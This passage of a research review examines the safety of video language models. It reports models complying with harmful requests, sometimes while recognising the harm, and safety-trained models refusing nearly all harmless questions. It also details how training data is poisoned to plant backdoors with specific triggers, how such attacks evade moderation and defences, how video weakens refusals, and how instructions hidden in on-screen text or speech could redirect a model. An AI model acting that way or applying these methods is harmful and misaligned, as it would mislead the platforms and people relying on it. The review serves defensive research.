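The training data of a video language model can probably be poisoned, but searches found no experiment that planted a backdoor in one this way. The PoisonVID attack by Cao and colleagues does not alter training data. The evidence for concern comes from related models. Researchers have planted backdoors in models that answer questions about still images, in some cases with about 200 examples, and in models that generate video, outline objects in it or predict what a car's camera will see next.

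### How planted examples create a backdoor

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a measure of how far its answers are from those in the training examples. With poisoned data, the loss has two parts:

total loss = loss on clean examples + λ · loss on poisoned examples

Each poisoned example pairs the trigger with the answer the attacker wants. These examples share little else, and the clean examples don't contain the trigger. The model can therefore reduce both parts of the loss by giving that answer when the trigger is present and behaving normally otherwise. *BackdoorVLM* notes that an attacker who only contributes data cannot change λ, which stays at 1. Someone who runs the training can change λ or use a different loss for the poisoned examples.

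The planted behaviour can be subtle. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attack in which the model writes a sensible caption for a picture containing the trigger, but includes the attacker's chosen text in it.

Accuracy tests miss a backdoor because the test data rarely contain the trigger. If 5 of 50,000 test videos contained it, a model that got all five wrong would lose only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. *PoisonForge* (2026) poisoned text models of 2 to 32 billion parameters to misbehave on one kind of task, and the planted content appeared in an average of 0.47% of their answers on other tasks. Larger models were not consistently safer. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) notes that such conditional behaviour can survive later safety training.

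### Where planted examples could get in

Many web datasets are lists of links, and each developer downloads the files separately. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2024) showed that some of the linked domains had expired, so an attacker could buy them and put different files at the same addresses. It estimated that $60 could have poisoned 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. This would not work on a list of YouTube links, because the attacker cannot buy YouTube's domain, but they could still upload new videos and hope that a developer collects them.

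Developers also share finished datasets and models. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes poisoned datasets and poisoned pre-trained models as the two routes attackers commonly exploit. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) reports that each poisoned version of LLaVA took only about 20 minutes to train.

Even a small downloaded component can carry a backdoor. In *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) poisoned the connector, or projector, without changing the encoder or language model. They trained it on one seed example, 49 altered copies and 450 clean examples. They then added small computed changes to other inputs so that the connector would treat those inputs like the seed.

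With a seed picture, the open model PandaGPT produced the planted sentence for 99.5% of altered pictures and 99.2% of altered sound clips. With a seed sound clip, it produced the sentence for 74.5% of altered pictures. It never produced the sentence for clean inputs. Wang, Bai and colleagues tested pictures, sound and text, but not video.

Attackers can also poison a model through a fine-tuning service, where a customer submits examples and the provider trains a customised model on them. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, warn that a malicious dataset can implant a backdoor with very little effort. An honest customer could also submit poisoned examples unknowingly, for instance by reusing a public dataset.

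Moderation models are also exposed to poisoning through the internal records that platforms train them on. Meta uses past reviewer decisions, and ByteDance used captions that GPT-4o drafted and annotators corrected. A backdoor in the model that drafts the captions could pass into the moderation model if annotators missed its effects.

Uploaders also influence these records, since they choose the videos that reviewers label. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related case in which a chatbot learned toxic behaviour from its users after its developers updated it on their conversations. An uploader has less control than those users did, because a reviewer who recognises a violation will label it correctly.

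### Evidence from image models

Models that take an image and a text prompt provide the closest evidence, because they have the same main parts as a VideoLLM. *BackdoorVLM* tested 12 attack methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The researchers fine-tuned the models on about 20,000 clean examples mixed with poisoned ones, so a poisoning rate of 1% meant roughly 200 planted examples. They tried to plant five behaviours:

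- **Targeted refusal:** the model gives a fixed refusal, whatever the user asks.
- **Malicious injection:** it answers normally, then adds the attacker's text, such as an advertisement.
- **Jailbreak:** it complies with harmful requests.
- **Concept substitution:** it names one thing as another.
- **Perceptual hijack:** it describes a picture chosen by the attacker instead of the one it received.

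The table shows how often the trigger produced each behaviour in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Planted behaviour | Text trigger, 1% | Pattern blended into the picture, 1% | Small patch, 1% | Small patch, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted refusal | 100% | 97% | 0% | 99% |
| Malicious injection | 100% | 94% | 0% | 96% |
| Jailbreak | 100% | 95% | 32% | 97% |
| Concept substitution | 73% | 70% | 17% | 65% |
| Perceptual hijack | 98% | 94% | 1% | 60% |

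When the trigger included text, every method tested succeeded more than 90% of the time on four of the five behaviours in both models. The fifth, concept substitution, was harder to plant, succeeding between 18% and 78% of the time. The success of picture triggers depended more on the model. The blended pattern produced a refusal 97% of the time in LLaVA but only 64% in Qwen2.5-VL.

Some triggers combined text with a picture pattern. For refusal, injection and jailbreak attacks, the text alone worked at least 98% of the time and the pattern alone less than 4%, so the models had learned to respond to the text and largely ignore the pattern.

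Text triggers matter for moderation models such as ByteDance's UNIVID-Lite, which also read text that the uploader supplies. If the training data contained one, an uploader could activate the backdoor by typing the trigger phrase into the video's title. Nobody seems to have published a test of this attack.

With the small patch, about 200 poisoned examples had almost no effect on refusals, but about 1,000 made the attack nearly certain to work. Attacking a VideoLLM that compresses its visual tokens might take a larger patch or more poisoned examples, but a patch that stays on screen throughout a video would appear in every sampled frame.

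The poisoned models still did well on ordinary questions about images. LLaVA's score fell from 76.7 to about 75.2 and Qwen2.5-VL's from 83.1 to about 81.7. The higher scores were measured before any fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning may have caused the drops rather than the poison.

### Is video harder to poison than still images?

Early research on video recognition suggests that a video model's training data can be poisoned. Recognition models assign a clip to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "running", rather than answering in text. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025) credits Zhao and colleagues with the first backdoor attack on video classification. In 2020, they reported that image backdoors were far less effective on video. They expected such attacks to fail when inputs had more dimensions, as videos do, when the resolution was high, when there were many categories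 with few examples of each, or when the attacker had to leave the labels correct. To overcome these difficulties, they computed a trigger to mislead the model instead of using an arbitrary pattern.

The condition about labels is the most relevant to moderation. An uploader trying to poison a platform's records usually has to work with correct labels, whereas someone who publishes a dataset can choose any labels. The shortage of examples is less relevant, because a large platform has plenty of labelled videos for its main categories.

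Later attacks worked better. According to the same survey, Hammoud and colleagues found that image backdoors transferred well to action recognition. Zhao and colleagues had kept their labels correct, which may explain part of the difference. Hammoud and colleagues also used video-specific effects such as lag and motion blur as triggers, and other researchers have spread a trigger across many frames. A VideoLLM that samples one frame every several seconds could miss a trigger that depends on the difference between neighbouring frames.

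Work on video segmentation supports the earlier, more sceptical finding. Zhang, Sun and colleagues found that standard backdoor attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time on segmentation models such as Meta's SAM2, which trace the outline of an object through a video. During normal training, clean and triggered examples changed the encoder's weights in much the same direction. The encoder's attention also stayed on the real object, so it never learned to treat the trigger as something distinct.

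Their own attack, BadVSFM, overcomes this with two stages of training that separate the model's internal representations of clean and triggered frames. In their example, the trigger makes the outline of an object disappear. The attack changes the training procedure as well as the data, so it would suit someone who publishes trained weights better than someone who can only contribute examples.

### Backdoors in video generators

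*BadVideo* (Wang et al., 2025) attacked LaVie and Open-Sora, two text-to-video models. A prompt cannot specify everything that happens in a video, so the attacker can use the unspecified parts. For instance, a background object or the scene's atmosphere can change over time in a way that conveys the attacker's message, while the video still matches the prompt. Wang et al. report that the attack evades moderation systems that mainly examine individual frames.

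Papernotes' *BadVideo*, a secondary summary, reports that GPT-4o detected the hidden content only 52% of the time, even with 16 frames from each video. It also reports that the attack succeeded about 40% of the time when 5% of the training data was poisoned, and more than 80% of the time when 20% was. The image models needed far less poisoned data, although their task was very different.

*BadAction* (September 2026) extends the idea to generators that a user steers through a scene. The attack plants training examples in which the video freezes after a particular pattern of camera movement. The trigger is the movement, so checking the prompt and the starting picture would not reveal it.

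### BadDreamer and the disappearing rider

The closest parallel to a moderation backdoor is an attack that trains a model to miss something clearly visible. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) does this to VaViM, a driving "world model" that predicts the next frames of a road video from a few earlier ones. A second model, VaVAM, uses VaViM's internal representation to plan the car's path.

The researchers used 28,130 training sequences from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Each has four frames for the video model to observe and four for it to predict. In the poisoned sequences, they added an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet to the first four frames and left the other four unchanged. The model therefore learned that this rider vanishes. An inspector who checked only the unchanged frames would find nothing wrong. The planning model was trained on clean data.

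The table shows the results when the rider appeared in all four observed frames.

| Outcome | Clean model | 2.5% poisoned | 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rider missing from every predicted frame | 18.8% | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Car keeps going when it should slow or stop | 17.5% | 83.8% | 90.3% |
| Both | 12.5% | 70.0% | 86.2% |

The backdoor was less reliable when the rider appeared in only some of the observed frames. In those cases, both failures occurred together 64.8% of the time at 5% poisoning.

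Both poisoned models scored slightly better than the clean one on the standard measures of picture quality and path accuracy, so a developer choosing by those measures would have picked a poisoned model.

More varied tests might have exposed the problem, because the model with 5% poisoning also lost a rider in blue clothes 34% of the time and a yellow bicycle 40% of the time. Both rates are well above the clean model's 18.8% for the yellow-helmeted rider.

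The exact rates are less certain than they appear in the table. The paper's appendix lists 28 validation windows for the 5% attack, but 92.5% is not a possible share of 28. Most of the rates in the table would fit a test set of 80 clips, which would give the 92.5% figure a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The differences between the clean and poisoned models are far too large for that margin to explain. But Shuai and colleagues tested one system with one kind of trigger, and they measured planned paths, not collisions in a driving simulator.

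BadDreamer shows that poisoning the training data, without changing the training procedure, can make the video model VaViM ignore a visible object. It doesn't show that the same attack would work on a VideoLLM. VaViM is trained directly to predict frames, whereas a VideoLLM is trained mainly to produce text, and a training example for a VideoLLM used as a moderator may contain only one word of text to produce.

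### How many planted examples are enough?

Most studies give the amount of poison as a share of the training data, and the shares vary widely. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision Language Models from Domain Shift* (Liang et al., 2025) reports a 97% success rate on image models with only 0.2% of the data poisoned. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks* describes an attack on the human feedback used to train chatbots that needed at least 5%, which its authors considered possibly impractical. Another study found cases where 1% was enough.

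A high share of poisoned examples can still mean very few examples if the dataset is small. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested one attack on text models with 20 poisoned examples among 440, or 4.5%. Someone contributing to a small fine-tuning set could supply that many by hand.

For large datasets, the number of poisoned samples may matter more than their share of the data. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could backdoor text models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, but backdooring it took no more poisoned documents. The backdoor was a simple one that made the models produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase.

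Whether a backdoor needs a fixed share or a fixed number of poisoned videos would matter a great deal to a platform. UNIVID-Lite was trained on a million videos. If a backdoor needed 1% of them, an attacker would have to get 10,000 planted videos into the training set, and the platform would have a good chance of noticing. If about 250 were enough whatever the size of the dataset, they would make up only 0.025% of the training set. The existing video studies don't show which is true because they varied the share of poisoned data within a dataset, not the size of the dataset.

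### Defences against backdoors

According to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), developers can defend against poisoning at three stages. Before training, they can remove suspicious examples. During training, they can limit the influence of any that remain. After training, they can look for signs of a backdoor in the model or its inputs.

Rong and colleagues developed BYE, a filter for fine-tuning data that works without being told which examples are clean. *Beyond Static Cues* (2026) explains that BYE and a newer filter, TCAP, use statistics on the model's attention to identify suspicious examples. It argues that attackers have more options than such filters account for, because attackers can place triggers in both the picture and the text.

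In *BackdoorVLM*'s attention maps, a small patch drew the model's attention sharply to one spot, while a pattern blended across the picture spread it more widely. A filter that looks for concentrated attention might therefore work less well on the blended pattern, which was the stronger trigger at low poisoning rates.

*Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs* (2025) proposes two changes to training. One randomly alters the pictures and text so the model is less likely to link a fixed trigger with a fixed answer. The other dampens parts of the model that respond unusually strongly. Across seven attacks on image models, these changes reduced the attacks' success rate by more than 99% and added less than 15% overhead to training.

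A company that downloads a finished model cannot use either approach and has to check the model's inputs as they arrive. A second study by Rong, Huang and colleagues found two warning signs in backdoored image models. When a trigger is present, rewording the question affects the model much less than usual, and the model's confidence stays abnormally steady. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) also intervenes while the model is in use, by correcting its attention.

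Attackers can adapt to such checks. *Phantasia* (2026) notes that two existing methods easily detect backdoors that always produce the same sentence. Its own attack makes the model answer a question chosen by the attacker, instead of the user's question, about the same picture. Because the answer reads naturally and changes with the picture, the attack evades both methods.

Most videos uploaded to a platform are harmless, so a moderation model that answers "no" to questions about violence is usually correct, however the questions are worded. If a backdoor made the model give the same answer for violent videos, the backdoor would be hard to detect just by checking whether the answer stays the same when the question is reworded.

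Removing a backdoor after training is also difficult. Wang, Bai and colleagues found that existing defences could not neutralise their poisoned connector without substantially harming the model's normal performance. Papernotes reports that BadVideo still succeeded more than 80% of the time after 100 further rounds of fine-tuning. Four standard defences were largely ineffective against BadVSFM.

No published work appears to test any of these defences on a VideoLLM. Meanwhile, a platform can examine violations that its model approved but users later reported. If many of them contain the same phrase, logo or visual pattern, engineers can remove it from copies of the videos and run the model on them again. A consistent change from "approve" to "violation" would be good evidence of a backdoor and would identify the trigger.

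## Does adding video weaken a model's refusals?

Unlike a backdoor, a jailbreak doesn't require tampering with a model, only access to the finished one. Video seems to make jailbreaks easier. Adding a video to a harmful question made most of the models researchers have tested more likely to give a harmful answer. Most models gave harmful answers even more often when the question looked harmless and the video supplied the harmful part.

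### Why refusal training may not carry over

Developers usually teach a language model to refuse after it has learned to write fluently. They give it harmful requests and train it to decline, either by showing it example refusals or by rewarding the best of several answers. Most of these requests are text, so the model learns which words and topics call for a refusal but may never learn to recognise the same topics in visual tokens.

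Developers turn this model into a VideoLLM by training it further on questions about pictures and videos, which could erode the refusals it has already learned. Alternatively, the refusals could survive, but pictures and videos could trigger them only weakly.

The evidence favours the second explanation. In *From Evaluation to Defense*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared language models with versions of the same models fine-tuned for pictures and video. The fine-tuning did not by itself make the models less safe, so the problem seems to arise when a video is part of the input.

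### Harmless-looking questions about harmful videos

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video-SafetyBench*, tested whether models respond differently to harm in text than to harm in video. They used commercial generators to make 1,132 ten-second videos covering 48 kinds of harm, and people checked the results at each stage. Each video comes with one question that openly states a harmful aim and another that looks harmless on its own because it refers to something in the video without naming it.

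Vague or partial answers are hard to classify, so the benchmark uses another model, Qwen2.5-72B, to rate each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues take the probability p(k) that this judge gives to each rating k and calculate an average:

score = Σ k·p(k), for k from 1 to 5

An answer counts as harmful if its score is above 2.85. For example, if the judge gives a 60% probability to a rating of 2 and 40% to a rating of 5, the score is 3.2 and the answer counts as harmful, even though 2 is the more likely rating. The method agreed with human reviewers on 91% of 1,132 answers. It wrongly flagged 12% of the harmless ones and missed 6% of the harmful ones.

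The researchers tested 7 commercial and 17 open models, normally with 16 frames per video. The table gives the share of harmful answers for some of them.

| Model | Openly harmful question | Harmless-looking question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 22% | 62% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 25% | 78% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 28% | 68% |
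| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 41% | 74% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 78% | 85% |
| Average of all 24 models | 39% | 67% |

Every model gave more harmful answers to the harmless-looking questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models inherit from their language models a strong tendency to refuse harmful text, but handle harmful pictures poorly.

They also conclude that commercial models are consistently safer than open ones, but this is true mainly of the Claude and GPT models. Alibaba's commercial Qwen-VL-Max gave harmful answers to 78% of the harmless-looking questions, more than many of the open models did. Developers have since replaced all the commercial models in the table with newer ones.

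Results also varied with the type of harm. With harmless-looking questions, the average rate was 47% for violent crime and 80% for "specialised advice", which the researchers say people generally consider low-risk. That category makes up 8.5% of the questions, so leaving it out would lower the overall average only from 67% to about 66%.

The main experiment compares two questions about the same video, so it does not show how the models would behave without video. A further test varied the number of frames. On harmless-looking questions, Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave harmful answers 66.9% of the time with one frame and 77.2% with 64, so most of its weakness was already present with a still image. Extra frames mattered more for LLaVA-Video-72B, whose rate of harmful answers to openly harmful questions rose from 52% to 72%.

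### Adding a video to a harmful question

Sun and colleagues measured the effect of video more directly by asking the same harmful questions with and without it. Their benchmark, VideoSafetyEval, has 11,400 pairs of videos and questions in 19 risk categories. The videos come from the internet and average about 52 seconds. A third of the pairs combine a harmful video with a harmful question, a third combine a harmless video with a harmful question, and the rest have harmless questions.

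The headline result is that adding video reduced safety by an average of 34.2%. If D is the share of answers to harmful questions that a judge model considers safe, the reduction for each model is

(D without video − D with video) / D without video

The 34.2% figure is this relative fall averaged over 21 models. The average share of safe answers fell by 23 percentage points, from 69.5% to 46.6%. The judge's ratings matched those of human reviewers on 92% of a small sample of 114 answers.

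Sun and colleagues reported a figure of 42.3% in the first version of their paper, in 2025. That version presented a different dataset, VideoSafetyBench, with 77,646 pairs, so the lower figure in the current version is not evidence that models have become safer.

The effect varied widely between models. Adding a harmful video reduced the rate of safe answers to harmful questions by a relative 25.9% for GPT-4o and 79.4% for VideoLLaMA3-2B, a small open model. VideoLLaMA3-2B answered only 18% of the questions safely with a harmful video, which implies a rate of about 89% without one.

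Sun and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to harmful content in the videos, but their results suggest that this explains only part of it. Even with harmless videos, VideoLLaMA3-2B gave safe answers only 21.5% of the time. Almost any video, harmful or not, seems to have weakened this model's refusals. In three other open models, the share of safe answers was 3 to 9 percentage points higher with harmless videos than with harmful ones. The two sets contain different questions, so these comparisons are approximate.

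The amount of visual input alone doesn't explain the effect either. When the researchers turned harmful still images into videos, varying the number of frames from 1 to 60 barely changed the results, but showing more of a real video did make a difference. The table gives the share of safe answers when models received one frame from the middle of a harmful video, nine frames combined into a single image, or the same nine frames as a video.

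| Model | Middle frame | Nine frames in one image | Nine frames as video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65% | 64% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 74% | 65% | 63% |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 56% | 44% | 33% |
| VideoLLaMA3-2B | 35% | 29% | 23% |

Showing Qwen2.5-VL-3B more scenes accounted for most of the fall, since presenting them as a video made little further difference. For the VideoLLaMA3 models, the video format also seems to have mattered. In *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2026) likewise found that attacks on eight open models succeeded most often with the most varied videos.

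It is unclear whether larger models resist harmful requests better. Sun and colleagues found that adding video did less damage to the larger models within three families, including Qwen2.5-VL. In *Video-SafetyBench*, however, the largest Qwen2.5-VL model gave more harmful answers than the smallest to both types of question.

Attacks can succeed much more often when they are designed to defeat refusals. *VideoJail* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reported average success rates of at least 96% on the open models LLaVA-Video and Qwen2-VL and 92% on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

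### Do models recognise the harm?

A model might answer a harmful question because it has not understood the video, or it might understand the video and still fail to refuse. In *V-DEAL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations. They tested six open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 5,020 videos from three benchmarks, including *Video-SafetyBench*, and gave each model eight frames per video.

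The researchers asked openly harmful and harmless-looking questions, each with and without the harmful video. GPT-4o-mini classified every answer as harmful, a refusal, or safe but not a refusal. The table gives the averages for the six models.

| Input | Harmful answers | Refusals | Other safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful question, no video | 14% | 77% | 9% |
| Harmless-looking question, no video | 12% | 41% | 46% |
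| Openly harmful question, harmful video | 36% | 53% | 11% |
| Harmless-looking question, harmful video | 48% | 14% | 37% |

Adding a harmful video to an openly harmful question raised the share of harmful answers in five of the six models and lowered it from 25% to 20% in the sixth, MiniCPM-o-4.5. These results support the main finding of Sun and colleagues, using a different judge and mostly different models.

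With the video present, five models gave harmful answers more often to the harmless-looking questions than to the openly harmful ones. The difference ranged from 2 percentage points in InternVideo2.5-8B to 28 in MiniCPM-o-4.5. MiniCPM-V-4.5 was the exception, giving harmful answers to 64% of the openly harmful questions and 55% of the harmless-looking ones.

The rate of harmful answers for the same model varies between studies. Given a harmful video and an openly harmful question, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave harmful answers 27% of the time in *V-DEAL*, 35% in *Video-SafetyBench* and 43% in VideoSafetyEval. The studies used different judges and at least partly different videos.

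Zhang and colleagues tested how well the models understood the videos by asking them to summarise each one and answer factual questions about it, such as whether a weapon was visible. Accuracy on the factual questions ranged from 81% to 96% and did not predict which models were safer. For example, InternVL3.5-8B had the highest accuracy but gave harmful answers to 49% of the harmless-looking questions.

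These questions are weak evidence that the models understood the harm, because a model can recognise that a scene takes place indoors without understanding its purpose, and a stronger model wrote the reference summaries. A more direct test used 300 videos from *Video-SafetyBench* to check whether the models recognised the harmful intent. Their answers at least partly matched the reference explanation in 90% of cases.

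If the same was true of the full set, the models failed to recognise the intent in about 10% of videos. Even if every such failure led to a harmful answer, that would explain only about 10 of the 48 percentage points in the last row of the table. So in most cases the models could probably recognise the harm but helped anyway. However, a model that can identify harmful intent when asked to examine a video may not do so while answering a different question.

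The researchers therefore also looked at the models' internal calculations. They took the vectors inside a model when it refused a request and when it gave any other answer, using separate datasets of text and images. The difference between the two averages gives a "refusal direction":

w = (average for refusals − average for other answers) / length of that difference

For a new input with internal vector h, the refusal score is the dot product h·w, averaged over four of the model's layers. A higher score means the model's internal state is more like the state that usually accompanies a refusal. In a separate check on answers to videos, a randomly chosen refusal scored higher than a randomly chosen non-refusal 85% to 96% of the time, depending on the model.

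In all six models, a harmful video with a harmless-looking question produced a lower refusal score than openly harmful text alone. In four of them, adding the video raised the score above that of the question alone, so these models had detected some of the harm. In Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the score was slightly lower with the video than without it.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models often understand harmful footage but do not reliably turn that understanding into a refusal. The refusal scores fit this conclusion but show only a correlation. In a further experiment, a prompt told the models to summarise the visual evidence and consider it before deciding whether to answer. Harmful answers to the harmless-looking questions fell from 48% to less than 1%. This also fits the conclusion, but a prompt that simply made the models refuse more often could have had a similar effect.

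Cao and colleagues found that models missed short harmful clips spliced into ordinary videos. The *Video-SafetyBench* results do not necessarily conflict with this finding, because most of the benchmark's videos are about the harmful subject throughout.

### Instructions hidden in a video

In a jailbreak, the user wants the harmful answer. An uploader could instead target a platform or viewer who is using a model in good faith, by hiding instructions in a video. For instance, the uploader might use on-screen text to tell a moderation model to approve the video, or a spoken sentence to tell a summariser to recommend a product.

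Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *May I have your Attention?* (2025), a paper on text models, describes it as placing malicious text in third-party content so that a model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. Refusal training offers little protection because a model would not normally refuse an instruction such as "approve this video".

An attacker could use frames, subtitles or speech. On-screen text works only if it appears in a sampled frame and remains legible after compression. Speech can reach the model through a transcript regardless of which frames are sampled, as in ByteDance's UNIVID-Lite.

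Searches found no study that measured how often instructions hidden in a video mislead a model in this way. The closest experiments are jailbreaks, in which a user tries to obtain harmful answers. Sun and colleagues wrote harmful questions into the frames of harmful videos and used the prompt to direct the model to them. The share of safe answers fell in all four untreated open models, for example from 54% to 25% in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. *TempJail* (2026) studied jailbreaks that use subtitles.

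These experiments show that models can read text in a video and act on it when the user wants them to, but not how often a model would follow such text against the user's wishes. A direct test would ask a model the same benign question about three versions of a video: the original, one with a hidden instruction, and one with neutral text of the same size and position. The neutral version would show whether the instruction changed the answer or the text merely covered part of the picture.

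### Refusing harmless questions

A model can also wrongly refuse harmless questions about a video. Sun and colleagues measured this with 3,800 such questions, some about harmful videos and some about harmless ones. Ordinary open models rarely refused, with rates of 0.7% for both VideoLLaMA3 models, 1.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 2.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Without the video, VideoLLaMA3-2B refused 15.7% of the harmless questions. Adding video therefore reduced its refusals of both harmless and harmful questions, which suggests that video made the model less likely to refuse in general. Some of the refusals without video may have occurred simply because the model could not answer questions about a video it had not received. *V-DEAL* reports a 41% refusal rate for harmless-looking questions without video, but this figure has the same problem and is not good evidence of excessive caution.

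Safety training can make a model far too cautious. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on VLGuard, a safety dataset of still images, it gave safe answers to 100% of the harmful questions about harmful videos but also refused 99.8% of the harmless questions. Models trained with VideoSafety-R1, the researchers' own training method, refused between 0.8% and 13.4% of harmless questions, depending on the model.

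Excessive refusals are a particular problem for moderation, where a platform needs the model to describe violent or sexual footage in order to act on it. Moderators ask harmless questions about harmful videos. The published refusal rates combine questions about harmful and harmless videos, so they do not show how often the models would refuse a moderator.

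## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

No published defence reliably makes a video language model report harmful footage that it would otherwise miss. Defences against jailbreaks have been more successful. In video tests of four open models, safety training raised the share of safe answers to between 86% and 96%, usually with little loss of general ability.

A defence can change how the sampler selects frames, process the pixels of the selected frames, change how the model is trained, or use a separate model to check the video.

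### Sampling more frames

An evenly spaced sampler is certain to take at least k frames from a segment of d seconds if the gap between frames is no longer than d/k. To cover a video of T seconds from the first moment to the last, it needs

N = k·T/d + 1

frames. Catching a four-second segment at least twice therefore takes one frame every two seconds. The table shows the cost, using the two levels of detail from the earlier example of token compression.

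| Video length | Frames to catch it once | Frames to catch it twice | Tokens for twice, 49 per frame | Tokens for twice, 196 per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 31 | 61 | 2,989 | 11,956 |
| 60 minutes | 901 | 1,801 | 88,249 | 352,996 |

The two-minute video is practical to process. The hour-long one needs 56 times the 32 frames used in the PoisonVID experiments, and at 196 tokens per frame it would exceed Qwen3-VL's input limit of 262,144 tokens. Heavier compression makes the frames fit but increases the risk of losing small details.

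The guarantee is only that the model receives frames from the harmful clip. Two harmful frames among 1,801 are about 0.1% of the input, and the model may still fail to report them. A platform could instead divide the hour into 16-second windows and ask the model about each one separately. A clip within one window would then supply two of that window's eight frames. The model would have to answer 225 times per video, and nobody seems to have tested this approach.

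Random sampling prevents an uploader from placing a clip in a known gap, but it leaves gaps of its own. If a sampler picks N moments independently at random, it misses the segment completely with probability

(1 − d/T)^N

Sampling 32 random frames from a two-minute video has a 34% chance of missing a four-second segment, whereas 32 evenly spaced frames would always catch it. For an hour-long video, a 95% chance of catching the segment requires about 2,700 random frames. Shifting an evenly spaced schedule by a random amount is more efficient, because it makes the exact sampling times unpredictable without widening the gaps between frames.

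For prompt-guided samplers, Cao and colleagues recommend randomising the number of frames kept. This would probably do little against PoisonVID, which already works without knowing that number and pushes the harmful frames' scores close to zero. Keeping nearly all the candidate frames defeats the attack on frame selection, but then the sampler saves almost nothing.

They also suggest checking a random sample of the discarded frames. Suppose a sampler discards 104 of 136 candidates, including all four harmful ones. A check of 10 discarded frames has a 34% chance of including a harmful one. If the same person uploads ten such videos, the chance of catching at least one rises to 98%, if the checker recognises harmful frames. These checks are better at exposing repeat offenders than at stopping a single video. With 3,600 candidates from an hour of footage, the chance that the same check includes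 a harmful frame from one video falls to about 1%.

### Protecting the relevance score

Cao and colleagues tested seven defences against PoisonVID, using LLaVA-Video-7B with the DKS sampler. The table gives the attack's success rate, averaged over six categories of harm.

| Defence | What it does | Attack success | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 93.2% | |
| AdvIT | Checks whether motion between frames is consistent | 91.2% | 2.0 |
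| PAD | Finds and removes suspicious patches | 91.0% | 2.2 |
| ComDefend | Compresses and reconstructs each picture | 87.3% | 5.9 |
| CD | Looks for manipulated training data | 85.5% | 7.7 |
| VLM-Det | Runs a harm detector on the sampled frames | 85.2% | 8.0 |
| De-Pois | Looks for manipulated training data | 84.5% | 8.7 |
| ERS | Combines relevance scores from several models | 77.5% | 15.7 |

The model failed on about 55% of unaltered clips with this sampler, so even a defence that removed the pixel changes perfectly would have lowered the failure rate by only about 38 points. ERS lowered it by roughly two-fifths of that amount.

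AdvIT does badly because PoisonVID applies the same pattern to every frame, which leaves the differences between frames intact. PAD and ComDefend cannot isolate a pattern spread evenly over the whole frame. CD and De-Pois are designed for data poisoning, which PoisonVID does not involve. They help modestly, which Cao and colleagues regard as a side effect of filtering out unusual inputs.

ERS works better because pixel changes prepared against one scoring model barely affect another. If three models each give a harmful frame 0.9 and the attacker reduces one score to zero, the average is still 0.6, which may be enough for the frame to be selected. The benefit could be larger with AKS or FRAG, which depend more on relevance than DKS does when selecting frames, but the researchers did not test this.

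All these figures probably overstate the protection, because the attacker did not adapt to the defence. An attacker who expects a platform to combine several scorers can prepare the pixel changes against all of them at once, and can also prepare them against a harm detector. Cao and colleagues point this out but did not build such an attack.

Adapting may weaken the attack, because one faint pattern then has to work against several models. When the researchers prepared changes against BLIP and CLIP together rather than BLIP alone, average success against LLaVA-Video-7B fell from 92% to 71% under AKS and from 91% to 81% under FRAG, but hardly changed under DKS. Each sampler in that experiment still used its usual scorer, so the results do not show how well the combined version would work against ERS.

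### Cleaning the sampled frames

Many older defences try to remove an attacker's pixel changes before a model processes the picture. In September 2026, Zhu and colleagues published DEFTEVAL, a test of whether such defences also help a VideoLLM find hidden footage. They combined:

- five models: LLaVA-Video-7B, LLaVA-Video-32B, LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, ShareGPT4Video-8B and VideoLLaMA3
- eleven defences, ten of them designed for images and one, VideoPure, for video
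- five attacks: PoisonVID with AKS, PoisonVID with FRAG, and the four-second segment, corner picture and overlay from the original insertion study
- three categories of harm: violence, crime and pornography.

This gives 5 × 11 × 5 × 3 = 825 cells. Each contains 100 videos whose harmful content the model had missed, using 32 frames per video. The harmful detection rate is the share of these videos whose harmful content the model detects after the defence cleans the frames, so the rate without a defence is zero by construction.

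The average was about 4%. Only about 25 of the 825 cells reached 25%, nearly all of them for pornography. One of the best results was 42%, for PAD on LLaVA-Video-32B with pornographic pictures in the corner.

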